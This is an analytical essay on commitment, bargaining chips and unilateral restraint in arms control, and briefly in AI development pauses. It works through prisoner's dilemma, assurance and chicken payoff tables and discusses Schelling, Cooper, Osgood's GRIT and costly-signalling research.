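# Commitment, bargaining chips and unilateral restraint in arms control and technology pauses

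## Commitment, leverage and signals in three simple games

Arms control is the effort of rival states to limit weapons that each could build. Its tools include treaties, informal understandings and moratoria, which are declared halts, usually temporary and without a treaty. Biologists have similarly suspended experiments they thought too dangerous, and some AI companies have promised to pause work on their most powerful systems under certain conditions. These are all forms of restraint, which means not building, testing, deploying or training something one could, usually in the hope that rivals will do the same.

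A government that is developing a new missile and wants a rival to give up a similar one can halt its programme now and announce that it has done so, or continue and offer to halt in exchange for a concession. In the second case the missile is a bargaining chip, a weapon that a state builds or keeps in order to trade it away. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, advocates gaining this kind of leverage for nuclear arms control with Russia and China. The worry about halting first is that the rival may then have no reason to offer a concession. But if the government continues, the rival may be unable to tell whether it plans to trade the missile away or use it.

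### Threats, promises and commitments

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom to choose. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer announces that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, because both know that he would. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

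The same reasoning applies to two drivers who want the same stretch of road. If one speeds up so much that he cannot stop, the other has to give way. The tactic works only if the other driver sees this in time, and if both try it at once, they crash. It also requires some way to bind oneself. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to do this, and that most of the available devices are ambiguous or unreliable. A government that swears never to build something can usually change its mind or be voted out.

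In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished commitments, threats, warnings and promises. A commitment fixes what one side will do. A threat fixes how one side will respond to the other's action, and the response is one it would rather not carry out when the time comes. "If you deploy, we will cut off all trade with you, whatever it costs us" is a threat. "If you deploy, we will deploy too" is often only a warning, since most governments facing a newly armed rival would want to deploy anyway. A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other side welcomes. In the definition Schelling came closest to endorsing, the other side can enforce or release the commitment as it chooses.

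Threats often need to be paired with promises. A state that says "we will build this unless you stop" won't sway a rival that expects it to build regardless, so it also needs a believable promise not to build if the rival stops. Such promises are hard to make between states because cheating may be impossible to detect and, as Schelling pointed out, the only punishment either side can count on is the one it can inflict itself by abandoning the deal. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gave North Korea's nuclear programme as an example in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005). A government that earns concessions by having such a programme has good reason to keep it, so other governments have little reason to make concessions in return for its promise to dismantle it.

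An unconditional commitment to restraint is a binding promise to hold back no matter what others do. Like the house buyer's bet, it fixes an action rather than a reaction. But the buyer has bound himself to refuse a concession, which leaves the seller to choose between agreeing and losing the sale. A state that commits to restraint has already made its concession, which its rival receives even if the rival gives nothing in return. Whether the rival matches the restraint or exploits it depends on what the rival wants.

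### The rival's reply in three games

Game theorists use small tables to analyze strategic choices. Here, two states, A and B, each choose to restrain or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. These payoffs fit a weapon that would let one side coerce or defeat the other if only that side had it, such as a missile force able to destroy the opponent's missiles before launch. Each government would rather have mutual restraint than a race, but it would most like to be ahead.

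| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and would race only if it feared that the other would. If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability p, then restraint is worth 4p to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer a world without the weapon will therefore build it if each thinks there is only, say, a 60% chance that the other will show restraint.

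Weapons that are unpleasant to own but worse to face without being able to respond belong here. Poison gas in the Second World War is a plausible case. Slantchev notes that the belligerents did not use it on the battlefield, partly because it was hard to aim and likely to harm their own troops, and partly because the enemy could retaliate with gas.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
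| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken takes its name from drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. Each side most wants to go ahead alone, but if the other is certain to go ahead, backing down (1) is better than a collision (0). The table fits a deployment that would lead to war if both sides made it. It also fits a technology that one developer could handle safely by taking its time, but that would end in disaster if two developers raced to build it, which is how some people see AI.

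If A binds itself to restrain and B knows it, only the top row of each table is left, and B picks the higher of its two payoffs in that row. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 by restraining or 4 by racing, so it races and A gets 0. In chicken, B has the same two payoffs, so it races and A gets 1. In the assurance game, B gets 4 by restraining or 3 by racing, so it restrains and A gets 4. If A binds itself to race instead, only the bottom row is left, and the results are quite different.

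| Game | Result if A is bound to restrain | Result if A is bound to race |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | B races: 0, 4 | B races: 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | B restrains: 4, 4 | B races: 2, 2 |
| Chicken | B races: 1, 4 | B restrains: 4, 1 |

The house buyer and the driver who cannot stop are both examples of chicken, in which a commitment to stand firm wins and a commitment to concede loses. The opposite is true in the assurance game, where committing to stand firm guarantees the race that nobody wanted and committing to concede ends it. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, so A's restraint only loses A one point and gives B three.

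Even in chicken, committing to restraint has an advantage. If neither side can commit and each has to guess what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each races half the time. A then averages 2, but one time in four both race and get the worst outcome, 0. If A commits to restraint, it gets only 1 but removes that risk. Anyone who thinks a payoff of 0 greatly understates how bad that outcome is will find the trade attractive.

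Schelling drew the same distinction using his own payoffs. He compared a prisoner's dilemma with a game in which one player will gladly cooperate once sure that the other will, and found that an unconditional promise works in that game but fails in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise has to depend on what the other player does, so that B chooses between 3 and 1 instead of between 3 and 4. Schelling also described a military case for unconditional restraint. A nation known to be close to having an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to forswear it, if it can find a way to do so, because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike while it still has the chance. The nation needs only that its enemy not attack in panic, and giving up the weapon removes the reason for panic.

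### What is left to bargain with

Leverage is the ability to make the other side better or worse off based on what it agrees to. It depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the disagreement point is 1 for each side. As long as A is free to race, it can offer to raise B's payoff from 1 to 3 and withhold the increase if B refuses.

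Once A has bound itself to restrain, failed talks leave A with 0 and B with 4, while mutual restraint would give B only 3. A may still be able to get B to restrain in exchange for trade, money or a concession on some other weapon, on terms that depend on how the two divide the gains. But A can no longer offer its own restraint on this weapon, so its unconditional promise has given away leverage. In the assurance game, the same promise moves the disagreement point from 2, 2 to 4, 4, so A gives away its leverage there too but no longer needs it.

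### Not knowing which game it is

The tables assume that both governments know each other's payoffs. In practice, a government knows its own payoffs fairly well but has to guess its rival's. During the Cold War, analysts usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) questioned whether the two sides had the preferences that define that game, using survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, together with both countries' public declarations.

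A later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), set out the alternative, a "perceptual dilemma". Each side most prefers mutual reductions and least prefers disarming while the other arms, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone. In terms of the tables, each side has the payoffs of the assurance game but thinks that its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The article's new evidence came from members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders.

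This evidence is only suggestive. Politicians have reason to say in a survey that they prefer mutual disarmament, and neither Soviet stand-ins nor foreign legislators could report what the Politburo wanted. But the possibility is serious, because two governments in a perceptual dilemma would behave much like two in a real prisoner's dilemma, with each government arming and describing its own arming as defensive.

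Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game, and B has them too with probability r; otherwise B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. If A races and B sees it, B races in either case, and A gets 2. If A binds itself to restrain, it gets 4 when B shares its preferences and 0 when B doesn't, an average of 4r, so restraint is worthwhile if r is above 0.5. If restraining alone gives A −6 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 0.8. Two people who agree on how likely a rival is to reciprocate can therefore still disagree about restraining first, because one of them fears the consequences of being wrong more than the other does.

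### Signals that a rival can believe

A government that wants peace can't prove it by saying so, because a government planning to cheat would say the same thing. Schelling observed that moves can provide evidence that talk can't, because moves bring losses and risks or close off later choices. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because someone with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

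Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) gives an example about threats in which a state in a crisis gets a payoff of 10 if its opponent gives in and 0 if it never starts the confrontation. Mobilising its forces reduces a resolute state's payoff by 5 and an irresolute state's by 11. The irresolute state won't mobilise even if it is sure of winning, because it would end up with −1, so the opponent can conclude that any state that mobilises is resolute. If mobilising reduces the irresolute state's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff leaves it with 3, and some irresolute states will bluff.

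The same logic applies to signals of restraint. Suppose both sides are racing and a convincing gesture would lead B to stop. With the assurance game payoffs above, a sincere A would go from 2 to 4, so it would accept a loss of up to 2 to make the gesture. An insincere A, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, would keep racing in secret and go from 1 to 4, so it would accept a loss of up to 3. If the gesture reduced both types' payoffs equally, any loss large enough to deter the insincere A would also deter the sincere one. To separate them, the gesture has to reduce the insincere A's payoff more. Scrapping the only factory that can make the weapon may do this, because a state that plans to cheat needs the factory far more than one that plans to stop.

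B also has to know how much the other side gave up. Schelling illustrated this with the old practice of exchanging hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her. A state that scraps an old missile has the same problem if its rival suspects that the missile was due for retirement anyway.

Governments can make a signal costly in two ways, which James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, named sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover, whatever happens later; Fearon's example is mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, typically because its leaders would face anger at home. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that this distinction helped scholars separate signalling from commitment, which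 they had often confused.

In a pause, a sunk cost may show B what kind of state A is, but it doesn't change A's later incentives, whereas tying A's hands does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that breaks a promise of mutual restraint while its rival keeps it gets 4 points instead of 3. A penalty of more than one point is therefore enough to make the state keep its promise, even if the promise was insincere. Real acts often combine the two. A state that demolishes a factory can't recover the money it spent on demolition, and the cost of rebuilding makes resuming less attractive.

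Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs to the two existing kinds of signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the rival does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In his experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. A refundable deposit that a state or company forfeits by resuming work would be a reducible cost, though the experimental results may not carry over to negotiations between governments.

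### Two meanings of a conditional pause

People who argue about whether a pause should be conditional often have different conditions in mind. In a capability-triggered pledge, a party promises to stop when its own system reaches a stated level of risk. In a reciprocal pledge, a party promises to stop if named others stop as well. A pledge can include either condition without the other.

| | Whatever others do | Only if named others stop too |
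|---|---|---|
| Stop now | "We are halting tests today." | "We will halt tests today if you do." |
| Stop at a stated danger level | "We will pause once our system can do this." | "We will pause once our system can do this, if our competitors pause too." |

If an AI company promises to pause at a certain danger level and mentions nobody else, its promise is unconditional towards its competitors, although it may seem cautious and heavily qualified. Once the company reaches that level, its competitors face the top row of the table, just as they would if it had promised to stop whatever happened. If they expect the company to reach that level, they can plan for the pause in advance.

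The two conditions also require different evidence. A developer can test its own system, without outside help, to learn whether it has reached a danger level. To learn whether others have stopped, a developer or government needs verification, a way to check that rivals are keeping their word, which depends on access to the rivals' laboratories, factories or test sites.

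## The case for keeping a capability until it can be traded

A government that offers to stop if its rival stops must be able to check what the rival does, and the rival must want the deal. Advocates of bargaining chips think a government that restrains itself in advance gives its rival less reason to want one. Cooper, a former Pentagon official who worked on arms control, makes this case in his study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence research institute.

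Cooper's example is a proposal on tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons that a country would probably use first in a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, recommended that the United States pledge not to develop or deploy new ones, withdraw those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate a treaty with Russia to limit and eventually eliminate such weapons. Cooper thinks the negotiation should come first, because the pledge and the withdrawal are concessions that the United States could trade for Russian ones. Once it had made them, he argues, Russia would have no reason to accept limits of its own. By his figures, the United States has 200 tactical nuclear weapons, half of them in Europe, and Russia has almost 2,000.

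It isn't clear how much Russia would give up in exchange for the American bombs. Cooper himself expects Russia to value its tactical weapons more as the war in Ukraine wears down its conventional forces, which would give it a reason to keep them whether or not the bombs left Europe. The United States might therefore lose little by withdrawing the bombs first, because it might not get much for them in a trade. This may be why Cooper wants the United States to build more weapons rather than just keep the ones it has.

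Cooper sees the same mistake in American policy since the early 2010s. Under Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden, the United States mostly replaced ageing nuclear weapons with similar numbers and types while asking Russia and China for talks. Both countries kept building weapons. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and a Chinese spokesman said China was still too far behind the other two to negotiate. Cooper compares the repeated American requests for talks to telling a buyer's agent that you are desperate to sell your house.

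This argument rests on Cooper's view that either superpower in the Cold War would rather have been ahead than level, so each would accept a balance only once it was convinced that it could not achieve superiority. He points to the two governments' positions on freezing their arsenals. Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze in 1967, when the United States was well ahead, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had more weapons and supported a freeze, while Ronald Reagan's administration opposed one because it would lock in the Soviet advantage. The reversal suggests that neither government objected to a freeze on principle, although Cooper admits that his account leaves out domestic politics and much else.

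Cooper accepts that restraint is sometimes reciprocated. George W. Bush cut American nuclear forces unilaterally, then made the cuts mutual in a 2002 treaty with Russia. But relations were fairly good at the time, and the United States had far more economic and military leverage. Cooper thinks American officials kept the habits of that period after the conditions had changed.

### What early restraint does to the terms

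Leverage affects the terms of a deal as well as whether there is one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are almost always many possible treaties that both sides would prefer to none, but that they rank them differently. To predict which one they will choose, economists often use John Nash's 1950 solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point (what each would get without a deal). Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, uses it to approximate the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and measures each country's gain against business as usual.

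Suppose that A and B can pay each other, whether in money, trade or concessions on other weapons, and that a point is worth the same to both. They should then choose the outcome with the largest total and share the gain equally. If that total is S and the disagreement point is (d<sub>A</sub>, d<sub>B</sub>), A gets

d<sub>A</sub> + (S − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>) / 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 6 in total and a race is worth 2. An agreement therefore gains 4 points, which the sides split equally, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3. If A has already bound itself to restrain, the disagreement point is 0 for A and 4 for B. An agreement now gains only 2 points, so A gets 1 and B gets 5. Mutual restraint gives each side 3, so A has to transfer 2 points to B to reach that split. A ends up with the same 1 point it would have had in a race, while B gets more than the 4 it would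 have had by racing alone.

| Game | Deal while A is free to race | No deal after A binds itself to restrain | Deal after A binds itself to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| Assurance game | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | None needed |

The argument doesn't depend on an equal split. If B were strong enough to keep the whole gain in the prisoner's dilemma, A would get 1 while free to race and 0 once bound. If A could keep the whole gain, A would get 5 while free and 2 once bound. In the assurance game, A still loses nothing by going first.

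If A doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, its choice depends on how likely talks are to succeed. Suppose again that A has the payoffs of the assurance game, and that B shares them with probability r and otherwise has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Without bargaining, A should restrain first if r is above 0.5. If talks are certain to succeed, A gets 4 from either kind of rival by waiting for a deal. By binding itself first, it gets 4 from a rival that shares its preferences but only 1.5 from one that doesn't, so it should wait unless it is sure that B shares them. If talks have an even chance of failing, waiting gets A 3 on average, and it should restrain first only if r is above about 0.69. The argument for keeping the weapon is much stronger when serious talks are likely than when the other side won't negotiate.

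### Going first in environmental negotiations

Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy, where a country might cut its pollution before others do in the hope of setting a good example. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, reached a pessimistic conclusion. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Each country benefits from the total amount of pollution that all countries cut, q, but pays only for its own cut, q<sub>i</sub>, so it chooses q<sub>i</sub> to maximise

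B<sub>i</sub>(q) − C<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>).

Each additional unit of cuts brings less benefit and costs more than the last. So if one country cuts more, the other's last unit is no longer worth making, and it cuts less.

In an example with two countries, each gets a benefit of B<sub>i</sub>(q) = 12q − q²/2 from the total cut q and bears a cost of C<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>) = q<sub>i</sub>²/2 for its own cut q<sub>i</sub>. Acting separately, each cuts 4 units, because at that point another unit would bring it a benefit of 12 − 8 = 4 and cost it 4. If one country decides to cut 6 units regardless, the other does best by cutting 3. The total rises only from 8 to 9, because the second country's smaller cut offsets half of the first country's additional 2 units.

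According to Brandt, Hoel also found that unilateral action could at worst increase total pollution. The reaction just described can't cause that increase, because the other country offsets only part of the cut. The early cut would need to have some further effect, such as weakening a later agreement.

Whether the result applies to weapons depends on how a rival reacts to restraint. Hoel's countries most resemble the players in chicken, who race when the other side holds back, rather than those in the assurance game, who would match its restraint. His result is therefore a warning about rivals who would treat a halt as an opportunity, but it isn't evidence of how common such rivals are.

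Brandt found an exception for cases where costs are similar across countries, but only one country has paid to find out that they are low. Other countries can't check its claim that cuts are cheap, but if it makes large cuts, they can infer this and may then make more of their own. A rough military parallel would be a state that halts a programme after learning that the weapon is less useful than both sides had thought. But Brandt adds that the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it will probably be disappointed.

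### When neither side knows the other's costs

Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that committing to large cuts makes a later agreement less likely, because it reduces what the parties can still gain by cooperating. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit*, turned Konrad and Thum's model into a laboratory game.

In this game, A and B can each contribute. A contribution is worth 10 to each player and costs the contributor 10 plus an extra amount that only the contributor knows. A player who contributes alone therefore loses money, but both players gain if both contribute. A proposes a payment to or from B, which B can only accept or refuse. If B accepts, both must contribute. If B refuses, each does best by contributing nothing.

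Suppose the extra costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and A's is 4. A's best proposal is to ask B to pay 2. B accepts if its own extra cost is below 8, which happens 80% of the time, and A earns 6.4 on average. If A is instead bound to contribute whatever happens, B already has the benefit of A's contribution, so it will add its own only if A pays it at least its extra cost. A's best offer is then 5, which B accepts half the time, leaving A with an average loss of 1.5. Averaged over all of A's possible costs, binding A lowers the chance of agreement from 75% to 50%.

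A could previously ask for something in return for its contribution, but now it has to offer B something in return for B's. The joint gain from an agreement has also shrunk, from 20 minus both sides' extra costs to 10 minus B's extra cost, so a narrower range of proposals would be acceptable to both sides.

The result holds only if the parties are uncertain about each other's costs, their agreements are enforceable, B has no reason to contribute without a deal, and B learns nothing about A from A's commitment. Enforceability is perhaps the hardest of these to assume in arms control.

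Hoffmann and colleagues ran the game with 360 participants at the University of Magdeburg, using whole-number costs from 1 to 9. They recorded 150 decisions for each combination of rules.

| What happened besides the offer | Agreements without a commitment | Agreements when A had to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No further choice after a refusal | 72% | 36% |
| Free choice to contribute after a refusal | 55% | 47% |
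| Free choice after a refusal, and a three-minute chat beforehand | 91% | 73% |

Commitment reduced agreement in all three versions, but the gap between 55% and 47% was small enough to be due to chance. The participants who had to contribute were partly responsible for the low agreement rates. In the version without further choice, they offered 0.77 on average instead of the predicted 5, perhaps because they felt they had already given enough. Some of their partners did reward them, but not enough to close the gap. With the chat, 39 of the 150 decisions were acceptances that cost the B player money, compared with one when A was uncommitted.

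One reason not to read too much into these figures is that Hoffmann and colleagues imposed the commitment, so B had no reason to take it as a sign of good intentions. They justified this by arguing that nobody would volunteer for such a commitment in their game, but governments sometimes do restrain themselves voluntarily, and a rival may learn something from it.

The number of agreements also does not measure the total amount of restraint. In the version without any further choice, a pair made 1.44 contributions on average without a commitment and 1.36 with one. The averages were close because the committed player contributed even when talks failed. The difference may matter little to someone who cares mainly about the total, but someone who fears a weapon as soon as any state has it would care much more about the number of agreements.

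### Weapons that are too useful to trade, or not useful enough

A common objection to bargaining chips is that governments don't trade them. A weapons programme employs people, and the armed forces come to depend on the weapon. To fund it, a government usually has to tell legislators that the country needs it, which makes it awkward to give up later. The nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines that Cooper wants as leverage already has defenders. The first Trump administration began developing it, the Biden administration cut its funding in 2023, and Congress restored the money the next year.

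In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that A's government would lose 2 points at home by cancelling the weapon. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 in total instead of 6, and B has to give A 1 point to get it. If the loss at home reaches 4 points, the two sides have nothing to gain from a deal, and the weapon is no longer a bargaining chip.

Cooper's evidence shows that bargaining chips don't inevitably become weapons a government wants to keep. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range forces in the START treaty, Washington cancelled Midgetman, a small missile designed to be carried by truck, before deploying it. Cooper also suggests choosing cheap sources of leverage and telling the public from the start that the aim is balance rather than dominance. That might keep some programmes tradable, though a later administration or Congress could still decide to keep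 the weapon.

A programme can also fail as a bargaining chip because nobody believes its owner would go through with it. If A would rather do without the weapon even while B keeps its own, failed talks leave A where it would be if it had renounced the weapon at the outset, so B only has to wait. When NATO planned to deploy new American missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits, Soviet leaders tried to stir up enough opposition in Western Europe to prevent the deployment.

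The holder of a bargaining chip must therefore be ready both to deploy the weapon and to give it up. In the prisoner's dilemma, A meets both requirements, because it prefers racing to restraining alone (1 rather than 0) and mutual restraint to a race (3 rather than 1). It still has to convince B that it would keep the agreement, since it could get 4 by cheating. In chicken, A would rather back down than race if B is racing, so it isn't ready to deploy unless it commits itself first.

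The two requirements conflict. A weapon that fills a serious military gap makes a believable threat, but generals and legislators will be reluctant to lose it. They might happily give up a useless one, but the rival would have little reason to offer anything in return.

### The cost of waiting for a deal

Building a bargaining chip may also provoke the race its owner hopes to avoid. If both governments have the payoffs of the assurance game but each doubts the other, B will see A's programme as confirmation of its fears and start building. An offer to negotiate may do little to reassure B.

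Cooper answers that American restraint has not prevented a race, since Russia and China have been expanding their arsenals for more than a decade while the United States held back. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks restraint would be enough, but Russia and China might still build faster if the United States did too. As he notes, some strategists doubt that countries arm mainly in reaction to each other. If they are right, an American build-up might not provoke Russia and China, but it might not persuade them to negotiate either. The case for bargaining chips depends on rivals responding to American weapons more by negotiating than by building.

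Even if both sides want a treaty, they may spend years arguing over its terms. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over an agreement and then have to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The longer they expect to deal with each other, the easier the agreement is to enforce, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

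With the payoffs used here, a side scores 2 points less in a round of racing than in a round of mutual restraint. A state that held out for five rounds would therefore lose 10 points. If it won terms worth half a point more per round, it would recover that loss after 20 rounds of the treaty, so holding out might look sensible to a government that expected the treaty to last longer. Fearon suggests that this kind of bargaining may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories that deal only with enforcement. Keeping a capability in order to trade it can therefore mean that both sides keep their capabilities for a long time.

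Cooper tries to limit these dangers by pairing a modest build-up with an ambitious offer. He recommended adding 25 to 50 warheads to existing long-range missiles when New START expired in February 2026, continuing work on the new cruise missile, and sending conventional medium-range missiles to Asia. At the same time, Washington would propose an immediate freeze on some of the most destabilising new systems and a treaty with Russia and China setting equal limits on all deployed or quickly deployable nuclear weapons, at or below the current American level.

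The offer would require much more of Russia than of the United States, because by Cooper's estimate Russia has about twice as many weapons in this category. China had perhaps 500 to 600 warheads in total when he wrote, so it might not have to cut any, but it would have to accept a ceiling on its build-up. Another 25 to 50 American warheads would hardly change what either country could expect without a treaty. Cooper describes them as a signal, and wants the United States to prepare visibly for a larger expansion in case Russia or China races ahead. Most of the leverage would therefore come from weapons the United States had not yet built. Moscow and Beijing would have to believe that it would build them if talks failed and stop if they agreed.

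## The case for restraining first to win trust

A bargaining chip works only if the rival believes its owner would give it up. Two governments that deeply distrust each other may never believe this. People who favour restraining first think this mistrust is the real obstacle. They want a government to give something up before it has a deal, so that its rival can see what kind of state it is dealing with.

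Restraining first to win trust makes most sense in an assurance game, where the two sides have nothing left to bargain over once each trusts the other to show restraint. A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would race however much it trusted the other side.

### Osgood's plan

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan of this kind in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. In an arms race, one side builds weapons, the other responds, and both become more afraid. Osgood wanted to reverse this process with a series of small conciliatory steps. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes six of his rules.

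A government using GRIT publicly announces each step in advance and presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It then takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. Without the announcement, the rival might mistake restraint for a budget cut or a technical delay. The announcement also lets the rival check whether the government did what it said it would.

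The government invites the rival to reciprocate in some form but doesn't insist on it. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, considered a step genuine only if the government didn't demand a matching one before or after it. A leader who faces no demand can reply without seeming to give in, and can choose a step that suits his own country. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as a reply. Osgood also wanted the government to keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival didn't reply, and even if tensions rose elsewhere.

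The government keeps its ability to retaliate throughout the plan, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook. Osgood thought nuclear weapons made a state secure enough to take limited risks for peace. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who thinks GRIT could help the United States and Russia today, writes that a longer list of criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the state if its rival took advantage.

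The steps in GRIT become riskier only as the rival reciprocates, so the policy is unconditional at first, when little is at stake, and more conditional as the stakes rise. The steps should also vary in kind, so that a cut in forces might follow a scientific exchange or a trade measure. A government using GRIT gives away some leverage with each unanswered step but keeps most of its forces to bargain with.

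In the earlier example, A had the payoffs of the assurance game and was unsure whether B shared them. Binding itself to restrain was worthwhile only if the chance that B did was above 50%. Suppose A instead stops a tenth of its programme and waits. If B shares its preferences, B reciprocates, both eventually stop completely, and A gets 4. If B doesn't, A loses only a tenth of the 2 points it would have lost by stopping completely, so it gets 1.8 instead of the 2 it would get in a race. The small step is worthwhile if the chance is above about 9%, provided that a hostile B reveals itself by not reciprocating.

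### Tit for tat and tacit bargaining

GRIT resembles tit for tat, the strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A player using tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Both strategies begin with unilateral restraint, but a tit-for-tat player withdraws it after a single refusal.

Copying works badly when players misread each other. Suppose two states, A and B, have assurance payoffs and are both restraining under tit for tat. B then mistakes a satellite launch by A for a missile test, so it races in the next round while A restrains. In the following round, A races in retaliation while B copies A's earlier restraint. If this continues, each gets 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it would get if both raced continuously. If A had ignored B's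 lapse and kept restraining, as Osgood advised, B would have gone back to restraint.

Patience does worse against a rival that always races. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A plays tit for tat against such a rival, it loses just one point, because it restrains alone only in the first round. If A kept restraining fully, it would lose a point in every round. Osgood's small steps reduce that loss.

Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* compares both strategies with conditional reciprocity, in which the first mover says exactly what the other side must do for cooperation to continue. Stating the terms avoids arguments over what counts as a reply, but a hostile government may dismiss them as interference or propaganda. Heinrich considers GRIT the most promising of the informal approaches, mainly because each step carries little risk.

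George Downs and David Rocke studied a broader class of first moves in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence another's choices through its own behaviour instead of through diplomacy. This behaviour can be unfriendly, such as imposing a tariff in retaliation for trade barriers. GRIT falls somewhere between tacit bargaining and ordinary diplomacy because it includes public announcements.

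Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race in which A could not be sure how B would respond to restraint. Suppose each side has been adding 10 missiles a year and A cuts this to 6. One kind of rival in the simulation would keep adding 10 whatever A did, another would match A's 6, and a cautious one would go halfway and add 8. If A's intelligence service overestimated the cautious rival's production by a quarter, it would count 10 new missiles instead of 8 and conclude that B hadn't responded. Downs and Rocke built some bias into their simulation and remarked that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. They tested seven strategies, and the best one for A depended on how likely A thought each kind of rival was.

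Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, considered other reasons why restraint may not produce the expected response, including deliberate deception and governments' imperfect control over their own forces. Even building defences instead of offensive weapons has an uncertain effect. If country A's defences make each of country B's missiles 10% less effective, B may buy fewer because they are worse value, or more because it needs more to destroy the same targets.

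### How large the first step should be

A token gesture is weak evidence that a state can be trusted. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes set out a version of his model with the following payoffs, which differ slightly from those used so far.

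| Type of state | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exploiter | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The two states play the game twice. Each knows its own type and believes the other is sincere with probability t. First-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, which measures the stakes of the first round, and second-round payoffs count in full. In each round the states choose simultaneously, and each sees the other's first move before making its second.

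Suppose t is 25%, and sincere states treat restraint in the first round as proof of sincerity. An exploiter that races immediately gets 2α if the other state is sincere and nothing if it isn't, an average of 0.5α. It gets nothing in the second round, because the other state now knows it is an exploiter. If it pretends to be sincere by holding back in the first round, it has a 25% chance of meeting a sincere state. It then gets α in the first round and 2 in the second, when it cheats. If the other state isn't sincere, the exploiter loses α. Pretending therefore earns 0.5 − 0.5α on average, which is more than racing earns only if α is below 0.5.

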